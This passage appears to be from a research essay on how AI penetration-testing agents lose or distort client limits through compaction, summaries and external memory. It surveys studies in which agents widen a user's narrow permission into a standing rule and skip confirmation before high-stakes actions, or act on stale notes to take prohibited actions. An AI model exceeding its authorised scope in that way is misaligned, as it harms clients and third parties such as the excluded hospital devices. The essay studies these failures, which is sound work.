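One reason for the design is privacy. Some customers don't allow OpenAI to store their data, so the application keeps the conversation and sends it back with each request. Bolin explains that OpenAI keeps a decryption key for these customers, but not their data, and can decrypt earlier reasoning when the application returns it. A penetration-testing firm has good reason to want this, because its histories describe its clients' security weaknesses.

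Privacy explains why the application carries the item, but not why the application can't read it. Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* explains a related case, the encrypted reasoning that models return between turns. Encryption lets a provider give the customer hidden state that the customer can neither read nor modify, and then check that state when it comes back. The same explanation probably applies to compaction items, since OpenAI's guide says they also carry reasoning forward. Keeping the reasoning could help the agent continue its work better than a readable summary that had to leave it out. Protection against changes also helps in a security test, because an intruder who got into the firm's stored history couldn't simply edit the item to put the hospital range in scope. But a provider could prevent undetected edits with a digital signature and leave the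 text readable.

An unreadable summary causes the most trouble when someone has to investigate a mistake. Suppose the agent read in `scope.yaml` that 10.20.8.14 was excluded, compacted its history, and then scanned that address. With a readable summary, an investigator could see whether the exclusion was missing, altered, or present but ignored, each of which needs a different fix. With an encrypted item, the investigator can read the history from before compaction and the commands from after it, but not the summary itself.

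OpenAI has made a similar choice elsewhere in Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reports that since June 2026 the main agent has encrypted the tasks it gives to subagents, at least with some models. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did this for privacy or to stop competitors from training on the text. Users have asked it to also save a readable copy of each task on their own machines. A similar copy of the compaction item would let an operator check for the exclusion, although OpenAI might have to leave out the model's private reasoning.

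## Rules kept in notes and external memory

An agent can also keep a rule outside its context window, in a file or database that compaction doesn't touch. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the manual for one such system, recommends using this external memory together with compaction, so that important information survives summarization. But a stored rule has no effect until the harness puts it back into the model's context. For a stored rule to guide the agent's next scan, five things have to go right:

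| Step | How it can fail in the fictional engagement |
|---|---|
| The agent writes the rule down | It saves scan results and next steps but not the hospital exclusion |
| The store keeps the rule | A later note under the same name replaces it |
| The agent finds the rule | It searches for open ports on 10.20.8.14 and gets old scan results |
| The harness loads the rule | It loads the start of a long file, and the exclusion is near the end |
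| The agent recognises whether the rule is current | It relies on the permission for 10.30.4.17 a week after Friday |

If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the rule would survive all five in about 77% of cases (0.95^5). Having the operator write the note removes only the first risk.

### MemGPT and tiered memory

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) borrows its basic design from operating systems. A computer moves data between fast memory and disk so that programs can use more data than fits in fast memory. MemGPT similarly moves text between the context window and a database.

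The part in the context window, called main context, contains fixed system instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit (the working context), and a queue of recent messages. Outside the window, recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds any other text the model files there. When the window fills up, MemGPT does roughly this:

```
if tokens(context) > 70% of window:
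    warn the model that old messages will soon go
if tokens(context) > 100% of window:
    remove messages worth about 50% of the window
    summary = model(old summary + removed messages)
```

In the fictional engagement, the opening message would stay in recall storage word for word, however often this happened. If the model copied the exclusion into its working context in response to the warning, every later call would include it too. Otherwise, the agent would see the exclusion only if the summary kept it or the agent decided to search for it.

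Searching can work much better than relying on a summary. When Packer and colleagues asked GPT-4 about earlier chat sessions, it answered 32.1% of questions correctly from a summary and 92.5% when it could search those sessions with MemGPT. But each question explicitly referred to an earlier conversation, which gave the model a reason to search and words to search for. An agent planning to scan 10.20.8.14 gets no such prompt to look up its rules.

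Du (2026), in the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, uses "memory blindness" to describe an agent that is unaware a critical fact exists in storage because a tiered system archived too aggressively. Du adds that bad decisions about what to move between tiers tend to produce no error message or log entry, just a slightly worse response, and that tracing them takes detailed records of memory operations that few systems keep. Du analyzes the design but does not measure a failure rate. In a security test, the response might not look worse, because a scan of the hospital range would return hosts and open ports like any other scan.

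### What agents are told to save

If an agent has a memory tool, Inspect can warn the model to save important information before compaction. Inspect's documentation gives key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps as examples. An exclusion might count as a key decision, but the model might not save it as one, because the client made it before the agent started work. The warning is on by default for most of Inspect's compaction methods, but off if the developer directly selects the model provider's own compaction.

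When an agent saves a rule to a file, Inspect removes the saved text from the message history after compaction, because the file now contains it, and keeps only metadata about what the agent saved. Suppose the client excludes a second range on Wednesday and the agent writes it down. If compaction also drops the client's message, the model's context may show that it saved a note but not which range the client excluded.

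Anthropic's memory tool gives the model a directory in which it can create, read, edit and delete files. The API automatically adds an instruction to look in the directory before doing anything else and to record "status / progress / thoughts" along the way. Isabella He's *Context engineering* (2026) includes a sample run in which an agent read four reviews of organisms used in research on ageing. The agent saved one file of about 3,000 tokens, in which it listed the files it had read, marked the session complete and then recorded its findings. The task asked for findings and contained no prohibitions, so the run doesn't show whether an agent would save a prohibition.

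Some systems filter their notes with rules that would reject most exclusions. The prompt in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), written for teams of agents, allows a lesson to be stored only if it stays useful without the names and values of the original task. An exclusion such as "leave 10.20.8.0/24 alone" is useless without its address. The prompt also requires an observed result that links the agent's choice to progress or to an avoided error, and obeying an exclusion rarely produces such a result. The filter is reasonable for lessons that should transfer to other tasks, but unsuitable for storing the limits of one test.

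*MemSkill* (2026) is a counterexample. Its agents develop their own instructions for saving memories, and one instruction, learned in a simulated household, is to save "constraints on actions". These include practical conditions such as the state of an object. The instruction covers only constraints that matter for the task, so an agent working elsewhere might still fail to save the hospital exclusion.

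Claude Code also writes notes on its own initiative. Anthropic lists four kinds: the user's role and preferences, corrections and confirmed approaches, ongoing work with its deadlines and decisions, and where to find outside information. The permission for the extra host, with its deadline, would fit the third kind. The model decides what to save based on whether it would be useful in a future conversation.

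#### Notes that are broader than the instruction

An agent that does write down a permission may widen it. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. A model judge rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than the user's instruction. Most turned a remark about one chore into a standing rule.

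Liang and colleagues then loaded the notes into new sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a large payment, where the agent should have checked before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without checking in under 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped the check in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The harness loaded every note automatically, so a failed search can't explain the result.

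An agent could lose the password caveat by recording an exception too broadly. Suppose four of the 40 accounts on 10.20.3.9 are test accounts, and the operator says the agent can guess their passwords without asking. The agent notes that the operator doesn't want to be asked about password guessing. If it follows that note exactly, it will skip the required approval for the other 36 accounts.

Keeping the user's exact words helps but doesn't solve the problem. When Liang and colleagues loaded the raw transcript instead of the note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs. In another task, the agent worked through a batch of already reviewed items, one of them harmful, which resembles working through a list of targets. There, transcripts were about as harmful as notes for most models. The scenarios were designed to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often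 agents go wrong in real tests. But the broadening happened after ordinary requests, with no attacker involved.

### How a stored rule gets lost or stays unopened

A rule kept in external memory can be lost when a new entry overwrites it. *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI* (Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam, 2026) describes CALMem, a memory system for chat assistants that stores each fact under a key and replaces it when a new fact has the same key. If the agent saves the target range and the exclusion under `scope`, then later saves the permission for 10.30.4.17 under `scope` too, the exclusion is lost. A similar loss can happen with Anthropic's memory tool. Its reference version does not allow the agent to create a file that already exists, but developers may let the new file overwrite the old one.

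People can also change an agent's external memory. Anthropic's Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in team channels, lets anyone in a channel read and change that channel's memory. If a firm kept its rules of engagement there, every member of the channel could edit them, including people with no authority over the scope.

If the rule is still in the store, the agent may see only a label for it. When the model lists its directory, the memory tool returns file names and sizes, and the contents appear only if the model opens a file. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents*, define a score for how well a label can stand in for the text behind it:

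```
self-sufficiency = 1 − H(text | label) / H(text)
```

H is uncertainty in bits. If you know only that the client excluded one of the 256 blocks in the target range, and each is equally likely, H is 8 bits. The file name `scope.md` removes none of this uncertainty, so it scores 0. A label that narrows the exclusion to the first 16 blocks leaves 4 bits and scores 0.5. The label "10.20.8.0/24 excluded" leaves no uncertainty and scores 1. A label with a low score is useful only for deciding which file to open.

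Claude Code by design loads only part of its notes at the start of a session, so a rule can be saved in them and still be missing from the model's context. It loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index, whichever comes first. It encourages the model to keep one line per entry and move the details into separate files, which aren't loaded until the model opens them. Subagents don't normally receive the main agent's notes either, so an agent that delegates the scan of a block of addresses has to include any exclusions in the assignment.

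Even after opening the file, the model may miss some of the rules or lose them later. The memory tool truncates files longer than 16,000 characters until the model requests the rest. The text the model reads is a tool result, so tool-result clearing can remove it unless the developer exempts the memory tool.

### Searching without a reason to search

Larger stores usually use similarity search. A small model converts each stored text and each query into a list of numbers, and the system returns the texts whose numbers are closest to the query's. CALMem runs this search automatically on every turn, including over messages that compaction has removed from the current session. It adds at most five passages to the context, each with a similarity score of at least 0.4. As the context window fills, it adds fewer and shorter passages, and once the window is 80% full it adds none. CALMem could therefore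 store the operator's exact words and still leave them out of the context when the agent chooses a target. Facts that the agent saved under a key are safer, because CALMem adds them on every turn of the same session.

*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a stored fact matters to a request but doesn't resemble it. In one task, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither message mentions almonds. The test included 125 such tasks, with 38 sessions of other conversation between the fact and the request.

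| Where the fact was | Recalled when asked directly | Applied to the related request |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's context | Not tested | 84.0% |
| In one of six memory systems | 76.0% to 100% | 3.2% to 14.4% |
| In a store with plain search | 53.6% to 97.6% | 9.6% to 16.0% |
| In a short file loaded every time | 98.4% | 68.8% |

The memory systems nearly always kept the fact, and the model could usually apply it when it was in context. But the systems put the fact into the model's context in at most 12% of the related requests. More searching didn't help. One system could search up to 15 times per request but applied the fact in only 4.8% or 7.2% of tasks, depending on the similarity model. The gap between the two columns is the main worry for an operator, because an agent could correctly list the excluded ranges when asked and then scan one of them an hour later.

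Li and colleagues tested personal facts, so whether this carries over to exclusions can only be inferred. They also discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks because the fact and the request looked too similar, so their figures describe only the hard cases. An exclusion could be easier to find, because a note listing "10.20.8.0/24" shares most of its characters with a request naming "10.20.8.14". But a search for the exact text "10.20.8.14" would miss that note, and any search by address might also miss a note that says only "no infusion pumps".

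The agent's purpose also makes the exclusion harder to find. An agent trying to get into a host will probably search its notes for open ports, software versions and passwords. The notes contain many of these, so the search succeeds and the agent has no sign that anything is missing. To find the exclusion, it would have to search for reasons to leave the host alone, and nothing in its assignment would prompt that search. This too is an inference, because none of these experiments recorded what a security agent searches for.

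*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. Agents inherited six one-line notes about a business and could check the source records of two before choosing an action. They checked the source of one note in about 20% of runs when it stated a prohibition, and in 67% when it left the prohibition out. Nakayashiki's earlier work found that agents mostly check the notes that support the plan they already have. However, these agents had all six notes in front of them, so the experiment measured what they chose to verify and provides little evidence about what they would search for.

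It also reports that when the note left out a prohibition that was still in force, the agents chose the prohibited action in 32 of 150 runs, and in 35 of 150 when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment. They almost never did so when the note stated the prohibition. In both cases, the agents could have seen the full record by making one check.

### A permission that expired on Friday

Suppose the agent writes the note "10.30.4.17 allowed until Friday" on Wednesday. The following Monday, the expired note is still the best match for any search about that host, because the search ranks notes by similarity and ignores dates. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) tried having a model check each retrieved memory for relevance, but this didn't solve the problem of outdated facts because the check had no information about time. Its proposed system stores the period for which each fact holds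 and retires facts when newer ones replace them.

Claude Code can record when the model last wrote a note. If the note says a permission lasts until Friday, the recorded date helps a reader work out which Friday it means. But if the agent edits the file the following Monday to record an open port, the recorded date becomes Monday, and the permission seems to run until the coming Friday. Including a calendar date in the note would avoid this.

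Deleting old notes can also remove rules that still apply. Anthropic advises developers to delete memory files that have not been accessed for a long time. An agent that keeps working on 10.30.4.17 may open the file with the expired permission every day, but never open the file that excludes the hospital range because it has no work there. Deleting files by last access date would then remove the exclusion and keep the expired permission.

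According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, existing systems can grant and check permissions, but almost none can revoke a permission at runtime, let it expire, or audit whether it was current when the agent used it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the underlying problem authorization decay. Asking for approval again at every step doesn't fully solve it, because people tire of the requests and start granting broad standing approvals. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents carried this kind of permission into tasks where it didn't belong.

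The client may also withdraw a permission early, and the agent must then connect the withdrawal to the right note. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tests memories of permissions that can be revoked, and some fail because they left out the identifier that a later revocation uses. If the client writes "we withdraw change request 14" and the agent's note has the host's address but no request number, the agent can't tell which permission has ended. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes a different error, in which one model writes the memory and another acts on it without the original history. In its example, the memory included a category from a business database that had no authority over permissions, which made a forbidden request look valid.

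Some changes make a rule outdated without mentioning it. If the client reports that it has moved the infusion pumps to 10.20.12.0/24, the note about 10.20.8.0/24 no longer protects them. *STALE* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models notice this kind of indirect change.

Nakayashiki measured how agents handle an outdated note, in this case a prohibition that a newer record had withdrawn. The agents followed the outdated note in about three-quarters of runs. When shown the newer record, they followed it in 145 of 150 runs, so the main problem was that they hadn't checked. Putting the date of the latest record next to each note had little effect on which notes they checked. But adding one sentence that told them to give priority to notes that limit a possible action raised the share of decisions matching the current record by 89 percentage points.

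Nakayashiki tested only withdrawn prohibitions, but an expired permission is more dangerous in a security test. Agents might handle expired permissions better, since they tend to check notes that support their plans, and a permission to attack a host does that. However, the sentence that worked so well directs agents to notes that state a limit, so it would not cover a permission that has lost the words "until Friday".

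## How hacking agents record their work and their limits

Researchers who build penetration-testing agents usually decide in advance what the agent will record, so their papers show whether the record includes a client's limits. Seven papers from 2023 to 2026 describe agents that record open ports, passwords, commands and unfinished tasks, but none describes a field for excluded systems or conditions on a permission. These papers are only a sample of published designs, and commercial agents may work differently.

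### Task trees

The best-known early design, *PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), grew out of a study of failures. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard direct attacks on practice machines while a person typed the commands. They looked for causes of failure in 195 trials and most often found that the model had lost track of earlier results (74 times), followed by invalid commands (55). The GPT models had context windows of at most 32,000 tokens, and one tool's output could take up thousands of them. The models also tended to focus on whatever had come up last.

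Their remedy, PentestGPT, divides the work among three modules, each with its own model session. The reasoning module keeps the overall plan, the generation module turns one task at a time into commands, and the parsing module condenses the output. The plan is a "pentesting task tree", which Deng and colleagues define as a pair (N, A). N is a set of nodes arranged in a tree, and A gives each node a set of attributes, each with a name and a value. In practice the model keeps the tree as an indented list. In the fictional engagement, part of it might look like this:

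```
1. Scan 10.20.3.0/24 (completed)
   - 10.20.3.9 runs a web server and a login service
2. Test 10.20.3.9
   2.1 Web server (ongoing)
   2.2 Login service (to-do)
```

Since an attribute can have any name, the top node could hold "excluded: 10.20.8.0/24". The exclusion would have some protection there, because PentestGPT checks the tree after each update and returns it for correction if the model has changed anything above the lowest-level tasks. But the published examples contain only services, findings and statuses, so an exclusion would be in the tree only if the model or the user added it.

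The parser handles tool output, web pages, source code and the operator's directives. If the operator types that 10.30.4.17 is allowed until Friday, a model may condense that sentence before the planning model receives it. The operator has to label each input by type, which separates directives from text found on the target, but the tree's definition doesn't require it to keep that label.

Deng and colleagues also switched off the modules one at a time. Without the parser, PentestGPT did only slightly worse, because GPT-4's context window could usually hold the raw output. Without the reasoning module and its tree, it completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full system. A developer could therefore probably let the operator's messages bypass the parser with little loss in performance. The operator can also question the model about the stored plan without changing it, which would be a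 simple way to check whether the plan contains the exclusion.

Later designs borrowed the tree. In *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (2025), Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues used GPT-4o for planning and Gemini 1.5 Flash for summaries. The summaries must contain only what the tools returned, not speculation. A separate step extracts passwords and other credentials so that they reach the planner even if the rest of the output is long. No similar step extracts limits. A person approves each command and could refuse to scan the hospital range, but Kobayashi and colleagues justify this review by the risk of model errors and damage, and don't mention scope.

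### Summaries that include the instructions

Most harnesses wait until the context is nearly full before they summarize. The agent in *AUTOPENBENCH* (2024), by Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, summarizes at every step, and its summary covers the instructions as well as the history. AutoPenBench is a set of 33 hacking tasks for testing agents. The autonomous agent built for it works like this:

```
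summary = model(instructions + full history)
thought = model(summary + last step)
action  = model(summary + last step + thought)
```

The model call that chooses the command receives the summary in place of the original task. From the first command onward, a rule in the task description therefore reaches that call only if the summary includes it, even when the whole history would easily fit in the context window. The summary prompt contains instructions to record what the agent has done and what it has found that helps with the task, but no instruction to record limits.

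Because the model writes each summary from the original instructions, an omission in one summary doesn't carry over to the next. This is a clear advantage over the repeated summaries that Codex and the Claude API can produce. A log that Gioacchini and colleagues published gives an example. The task specified a network range and required the agent to enter the target as a particular user. The summary in step 3 left out the range, and the one in step 4 restored it. The task reminder in step 4 was to try other methods or credentials, with no mention of the required user, but that requirement was back in step 5.

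Neither gap caused any harm in the log. In a real test, a gap of one step could cause harm if the agent targeted 10.20.8.14 during that step. If each summary had a 1% chance of omitting the exclusion, the agent would choose about three commands without it over 300 steps. That is far better than losing the rule permanently on the first day, but any of those three commands could attack a hospital device.

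Gioacchini and colleagues also built an assisted version, in which a person gives the agent one sub-task at a time. When the agent finishes a sub-task, it writes a report, empties its working memory and waits for new instructions. If the person mentioned the hospital exclusion only in the first sub-task, the agent would not have it in the second unless the report or the person repeated it.

The assisted agent solved 64% of the tasks, compared with 21% for the autonomous one. Gioacchini and colleagues partly credit regularly clearing the agent's memory, which removes uninformative text. The person's guidance probably also helped a good deal, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

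#### The service that GPT-4o forgot

Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, ran PentestGPT on 13 practice machines, divided into 152 tasks. On one machine, Symfonos 2, GPT-4o obtained credentials for SSH, a remote login service, but failed the task because it had already forgotten that the machine offered SSH. Isozaki and colleagues suspect it forgot because each PentestGPT module received only the last five exchanges. Both models they tested also did worse in the later stages of a test.

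In response, they added a summary of summaries, which covers the whole test and which a model updates after each step. The reasoning module receives it along with the latest summary. It is meant to keep everything important, "such as which services are vulnerable and which are not". Unlike AutoPenBench's summaries, each version builds on the previous one, so losses can accumulate with each update.

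They tested this and two further additions on two machines. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Version | Exploitation tasks | All other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 2 of 5 | 7 of 16 |
| With a summary of summaries | 4 of 5 | 7 of 16 |
| With a structured to-do list | 4 of 5 | 8 of 16 |
| With searchable reference material | 4 of 5 | 10 of 16 |

With the summary of summaries, the agent completed two more tasks, both in exploitation. This is weak evidence because Isozaki and colleagues ran each version only once per machine. They also tested it only on Llama 3.1 405B, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have remembered SSH with it.

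The to-do list replaced the task tree. The model could add tasks, remove them or change their status, but it had trouble deciding what to remove. On Symfonos 2 it filled the list with one group of files and kept working on them, ignoring corrections. When Isozaki and colleagues pushed it to delete more, it also deleted tasks it would need later. If the operator had entered "stay out of 10.20.8.0/24" as a task, the model might have deleted it or marked it as done.

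### Logs and databases

Several designs from 2026 rely less on prose. *APT-Agent* (Li, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) keeps a log with three fields per entry: the step number, the command, and whether it succeeded. A model judges the outcome, but the log is not summarized. Each time the model has to choose a command, the harness gives it the complete log for the current stage of the test.

Li and colleagues compared this log with more usual kinds of memory, in five runs each:

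| Memory | Successful runs | Duplicated commands |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 2 | 40.5% |
| Interpreted results only | 2 | 49.2% |
| Periodic summaries | 1 | 68.8% |
| Command log | 5 | 16.7% |

Summaries did worst, according to Li and colleagues because they often left out essential details. Each method had only five runs, but in a larger test the agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs with the log and 46 of 70 without it. This is fairly good evidence that a short, exact record can work better than either a summary or the full history for avoiding repeated mistakes.

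The log has no field for a rule, though, and obeying the hospital exclusion would leave no entry in it. It also can't mark an action as forbidden. If the client refuses a request to guess passwords on 10.20.3.9 and the harness logs the attempt as "fail", the entry would discourage the agent from repeating that command, but the agent could reasonably try another way to guess the same passwords.

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu et al., 2026) describes PentestGPT v2, an agent that keeps a database outside the context window. The database stores hosts, services, credentials, active sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a timestamp and a link to where the agent found it. When the agent works on a host, the harness loads the facts about that host, the steps that led there and short summaries of other lines of attack. Once the context is 40% full, a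 model starts condensing the less relevant parts. Beyond 70%, the harness deletes older steps but preserves findings. An exclusion in the rules of engagement would need separate protection, because it isn't a finding.

The planner that Deng and colleagues describe can also abandon a line of attack it judges too difficult, and reconsider it if the agent discovers new credentials. If an agent dropped a host because the client had excluded it, but recorded only that it had dropped the host, the planner could reconsider that host after the agent found a new password.

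#### Coverage memory

PentestGPT's maintainers have also released an autonomous version, described in *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman et al., 2026). One model, the Supervisor, chooses the next task, and another, the Executor, carries it out. Both start a fresh session each time they run. Ordinary software checks the plan and keeps the full record in a database. From it, the Supervisor receives the open tasks, four recently closed ones, six recent observations, whatever the current work depends on, and a little history.

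Each observation must be an exact excerpt of real command output, so no model can reword it. The operator's messages aren't command output, so an exclusion could become an observation only if the agent read it from a file such as `scope.yaml`. Even then, the Supervisor could stop seeing it after six newer observations, although it would remain in the database.

Lovelace and colleagues added a coverage memory, a record of the parts of the target that the agent has already examined. Software copies every observation into notes, which the Supervisor can consult before proposing more exploration. The researchers also tried the idea on the older PentestGPT, where the model itself writes a running list of findings and dead ends.

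At first the Executor could read the notes too. It sometimes used its limited turns to read them, and in one case ran out of turns one step short of its goal, so Lovelace and colleagues restricted the notes to the Supervisor. This made sense for their purpose, but if the notes had contained the hospital exclusion, the Executor, which types the commands, could no longer have looked it up.

### What the records contain

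The table shows which parts of each design could hold a client's limits. "Not stated" means that the paper doesn't describe such a field.

| Design | What it records | Who summarizes | Targets | Exclusions or caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 2023 | Task tree with findings and statuses | A model | In the user's objective; free-form attributes possible | Not stated |
| AutoPenBench, autonomous | Full history, with a new summary each step | The agent's model | "Identified target" line in the published log | Not stated |
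| AutoPenBench, assisted | History of one sub-task, then a report | The agent's model | In the sub-task, if the person names them | Not stated |
| Summary of summaries, 2024 | Running summary of the test | A model | Not stated | Not stated |
| To-do list, 2024 | Tasks and statuses | A model | Not stated | No field; a fixed prompt bans two methods |
| Semi-autonomous agent, 2025 | Task tree, results, credentials | A separate model | Not stated | Not stated |
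| APT-Agent, 2026 | Step, command, success or failure | Nobody | No field; the operator supplies the address | No field |
| PentestGPT v2, 2026 | Hosts, services, credentials, sessions, vulnerabilities | A model, as the context fills | Discovered hosts | Not stated |
| Autonomous PentestGPT, 2026 | Tasks, attempts, observations | Nobody; software selects entries | A target for each task | Not stated; software "controls scope" |
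| Coverage memory, autonomous | Copies of observations | Nobody; software copies them | Not stated | Not stated |
| Coverage memory, older version | Findings and dead ends | The agent's model | Not stated | Not stated |

When a design does record targets, it usually lists the ones the agent has found or plans to work on next, rather than the ones the client authorized. An agent that had lost the exclusion could enter 10.20.8.14 as the target of its next task, and nothing else in the record would show that the address was off limits.

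Autonomous PentestGPT may be an exception. Lovelace and colleagues write that its software controls scope, which could include a list of forbidden addresses, but they don't explain how it does so. OWASP's standard for autonomous testing calls for such deny lists.

PentestGPT v2 looks like the easiest design to adapt, because it already loads its stored information about the host it is working on. A developer could add a field marking each host as authorized or excluded, but the agent creates a host's entry when it discovers the host, usually by scanning it. Most of the 256 addresses the client excluded would have no entry when the agent first considers them, so the harness would have to check each address against the excluded range before the agent scans it.

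Adding a field also wouldn't help if the software misread it. While testing autonomous PentestGPT, Lovelace and colleagues found that it rejected tasks containing phrases such as "do not read the flag" (a flag is the hidden file that proves success) because it detected the mention of reading the flag but missed the "do not". They fixed the error, which had only blocked legitimate work. A similar error in a program that extracts targets from a prompt could turn "do not scan 10.20.8.0/24" into a request to scan that range.

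In Isozaki and colleagues' to-do list system, the prompt for adding tasks includes instructions not to attack the operating system's kernel or use automated vulnerability scanners. The harness sends this fixed text with every request for new tasks, so summarization can't remove these limits, though this protection may be accidental.

### Forgotten findings and forgotten rules

Researchers disagree on whether forgetting still limits these agents. Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five earlier systems and attributed 18% to forgotten context, such as credentials the agent had found and then lost. They also added the parts of PentestGPT v2 one at a time. Adding the memory, which came last, raised the share of web tasks solved from 77% to 85% and the number of hosts taken over in a five-host network from three to four.

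The same paper argues that much of the earlier work on memory only made up for small context windows. The five systems solved between 27% and 39% of the web tasks with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the choice of design mattered less with GPT-5. But a larger window doesn't remove the problem. Deng and colleagues also report that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the context was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

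Lovelace and colleagues found no benefit from adding memory to PentestGPT. They ran the autonomous version with Claude Opus 4.8 on three practice machines, and it solved all three in every counted trial, with or without coverage memory. On one machine, the memory seemed to reduce the average number of Supervisor decisions from 9.0 to 6.3. But each version had only three trials, and the agent never repeated an exploration task in any of them, so there was no forgetting for the memory to correct. On the older PentestGPT, the model-written list didn't change the number of steps but nearly tripled the reasoning time per step, from 99 to 287 seconds.

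Lovelace and colleagues then ran Claude Opus 5 on a longer target without coverage memory. All three runs failed, again without repeating a task. The agent kept dividing the same parts of the target into new tasks and rarely acted on what it had found. They therefore suspect that planning limits these agents more than memory does. However, an older model, Kimi K2.5, did reanalyse the same data as if for the first time.

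These results don't carry over to rules. Lovelace and colleagues detect forgetting by looking for repeated work, which is a sensible way to tell whether an agent has lost a finding. But this method would miss a lost exclusion, because an agent scanning the excluded hospital range for the first time wouldn't be repeating any work. Better planning wouldn't help either, since an agent that ignores an exclusion can still plan an effective attack on the excluded machine.

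### What the tests count as success

All seven papers tested their agents on systems that exist to be attacked:

| Tests of | Targets | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 2023 | Practice machines and a hacking contest | Sub-tasks, machines and challenges completed |
| AutoPenBench | 33 tasks in isolated containers | Finding the flag, and steps towards it |
| Summary of summaries | Two practice machines | Tasks completed |
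| Semi-autonomous agent | One practice machine | No score, only a description |
| APT-Agent | Seven services on one practice machine | Retrieving a file |
| PentestGPT v2 | Web tasks, practice machines, a five-host network and a live contest | Tasks solved and machines taken over |
| Coverage memory | Three practice machines, and a fourth without the memory | Reaching the goal, sub-tasks and cost |

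None of the papers describes a machine that the agent could reach but had to leave alone. Most of the tests had one target at a time, so there was nothing nearby to exclude. The papers don't list everything on their networks, so some reachable machines may not have been permitted targets. Staying within a permitted range earned no points in any of the tests.

In the five-host network, an agent could even score higher by forgetting a rule of engagement. PentestGPT v2 took over four of the five hosts, and taking over the fifth would have raised its score. If a client had excluded one host, an agent that obeyed could score at most four, while one that forgot the exclusion could score five.

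Isozaki and colleagues report a case in which forgetting may have helped. Llama 3.1 405B never retained the address of its target, which is about the most basic fact in any rules of engagement, yet it did better than GPT-4o on seven of the 13 machines and worse on only two. The researchers speculate that Llama's poor memory made it more likely to change course, while GPT-4o kept returning to approaches that had failed. The missing address did little harm because a person supplied or corrected details along the way.

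In several of these studies, people ran or approved the commands. A tester might notice an address in the hospital range and stop. But to test the model fairly, Deng and colleagues in 2023 told their testers to run its commands unchanged, even when they saw an obvious error. Lovelace and colleagues did much the same with the older PentestGPT. APT-Agent needs no human input after the operator enters the target's address.

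The researchers could also have used these tests to study how well agents follow rules. Deng and colleagues in 2023, Isozaki and colleagues, and Lovelace and colleagues all banned general-purpose vulnerability scanners, so their agents had at least one prohibition to remember. None of the three papers reports how often an agent proposed a banned scanner, or whether this became more common as the test went on. AutoPenBench's example task names a range of 256 addresses inside a network of 65,536. Its published logs record every command, so someone could still check whether the agents stayed within that range.

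## Measuring whether a rule survives

Testing whether an agent still has its rules requires separate scores for retention and compliance. Counting the machines it takes over doesn't show whether it still has them. Several studies from 2026 measure retention, compliance or both, but in email, coding and research agents rather than penetration-testing agents.

### One run in Anthropic's cookbook

Besides the run with the memory tool, the March 2026 example by He includes a small retention test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to read eight reviews of research organisms, in two batches of four, and record a note after each batch. After the second batch, the API replaced roughly 330,000 tokens of context with a summary of about 2,783. The program then searched the summary for six facts. It found all three that were central to the task, such as the shortest-lived vertebrate in ageing research, but none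 of the three obscure figures from appendix tables.

This was a single run with a crude check. For two of the central facts, the program looked only for the numbers "18" and "60", which could match unrelated figures. All six facts were findings, and an exclusion fits neither group because it is central to a client but as short as a figure in an appendix. In a run without compaction, the whole task prompt made up about 0.1% of the final context, and the documents made up 96%.

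In the same run, the agent probably followed an instruction that its summary kept, even though the printed log doesn't show it recording the required note. According to the summary, the agent had read the second batch but had not yet recorded the note. After that, the log lists only two searches and a final answer. However, the program doesn't print tool calls on the turn when compaction happens, and it would have ended the session there if the agent had made none, so the agent must have made at least one call that the log omits. The context on the next turn was also about 2,000 tokens larger than the summary, system prompt and tool definitions can explain, which is roughly the length of a note. Anyone scoring compliance needs a complete record of the agent's actions, because a gap in the log can look like a violation or hide one.

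### What task scores miss

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured how agents perform as their histories grow. It used 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from emails and course pages into a spreadsheet. The instructions stayed the same while the amount of data the agent had to read rose from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model had 75 runs at each length.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
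|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |

More data also means more work, so the decline isn't purely an effect of length. At 128,000 tokens, Zeng and colleagues then tried several ways of managing the context:

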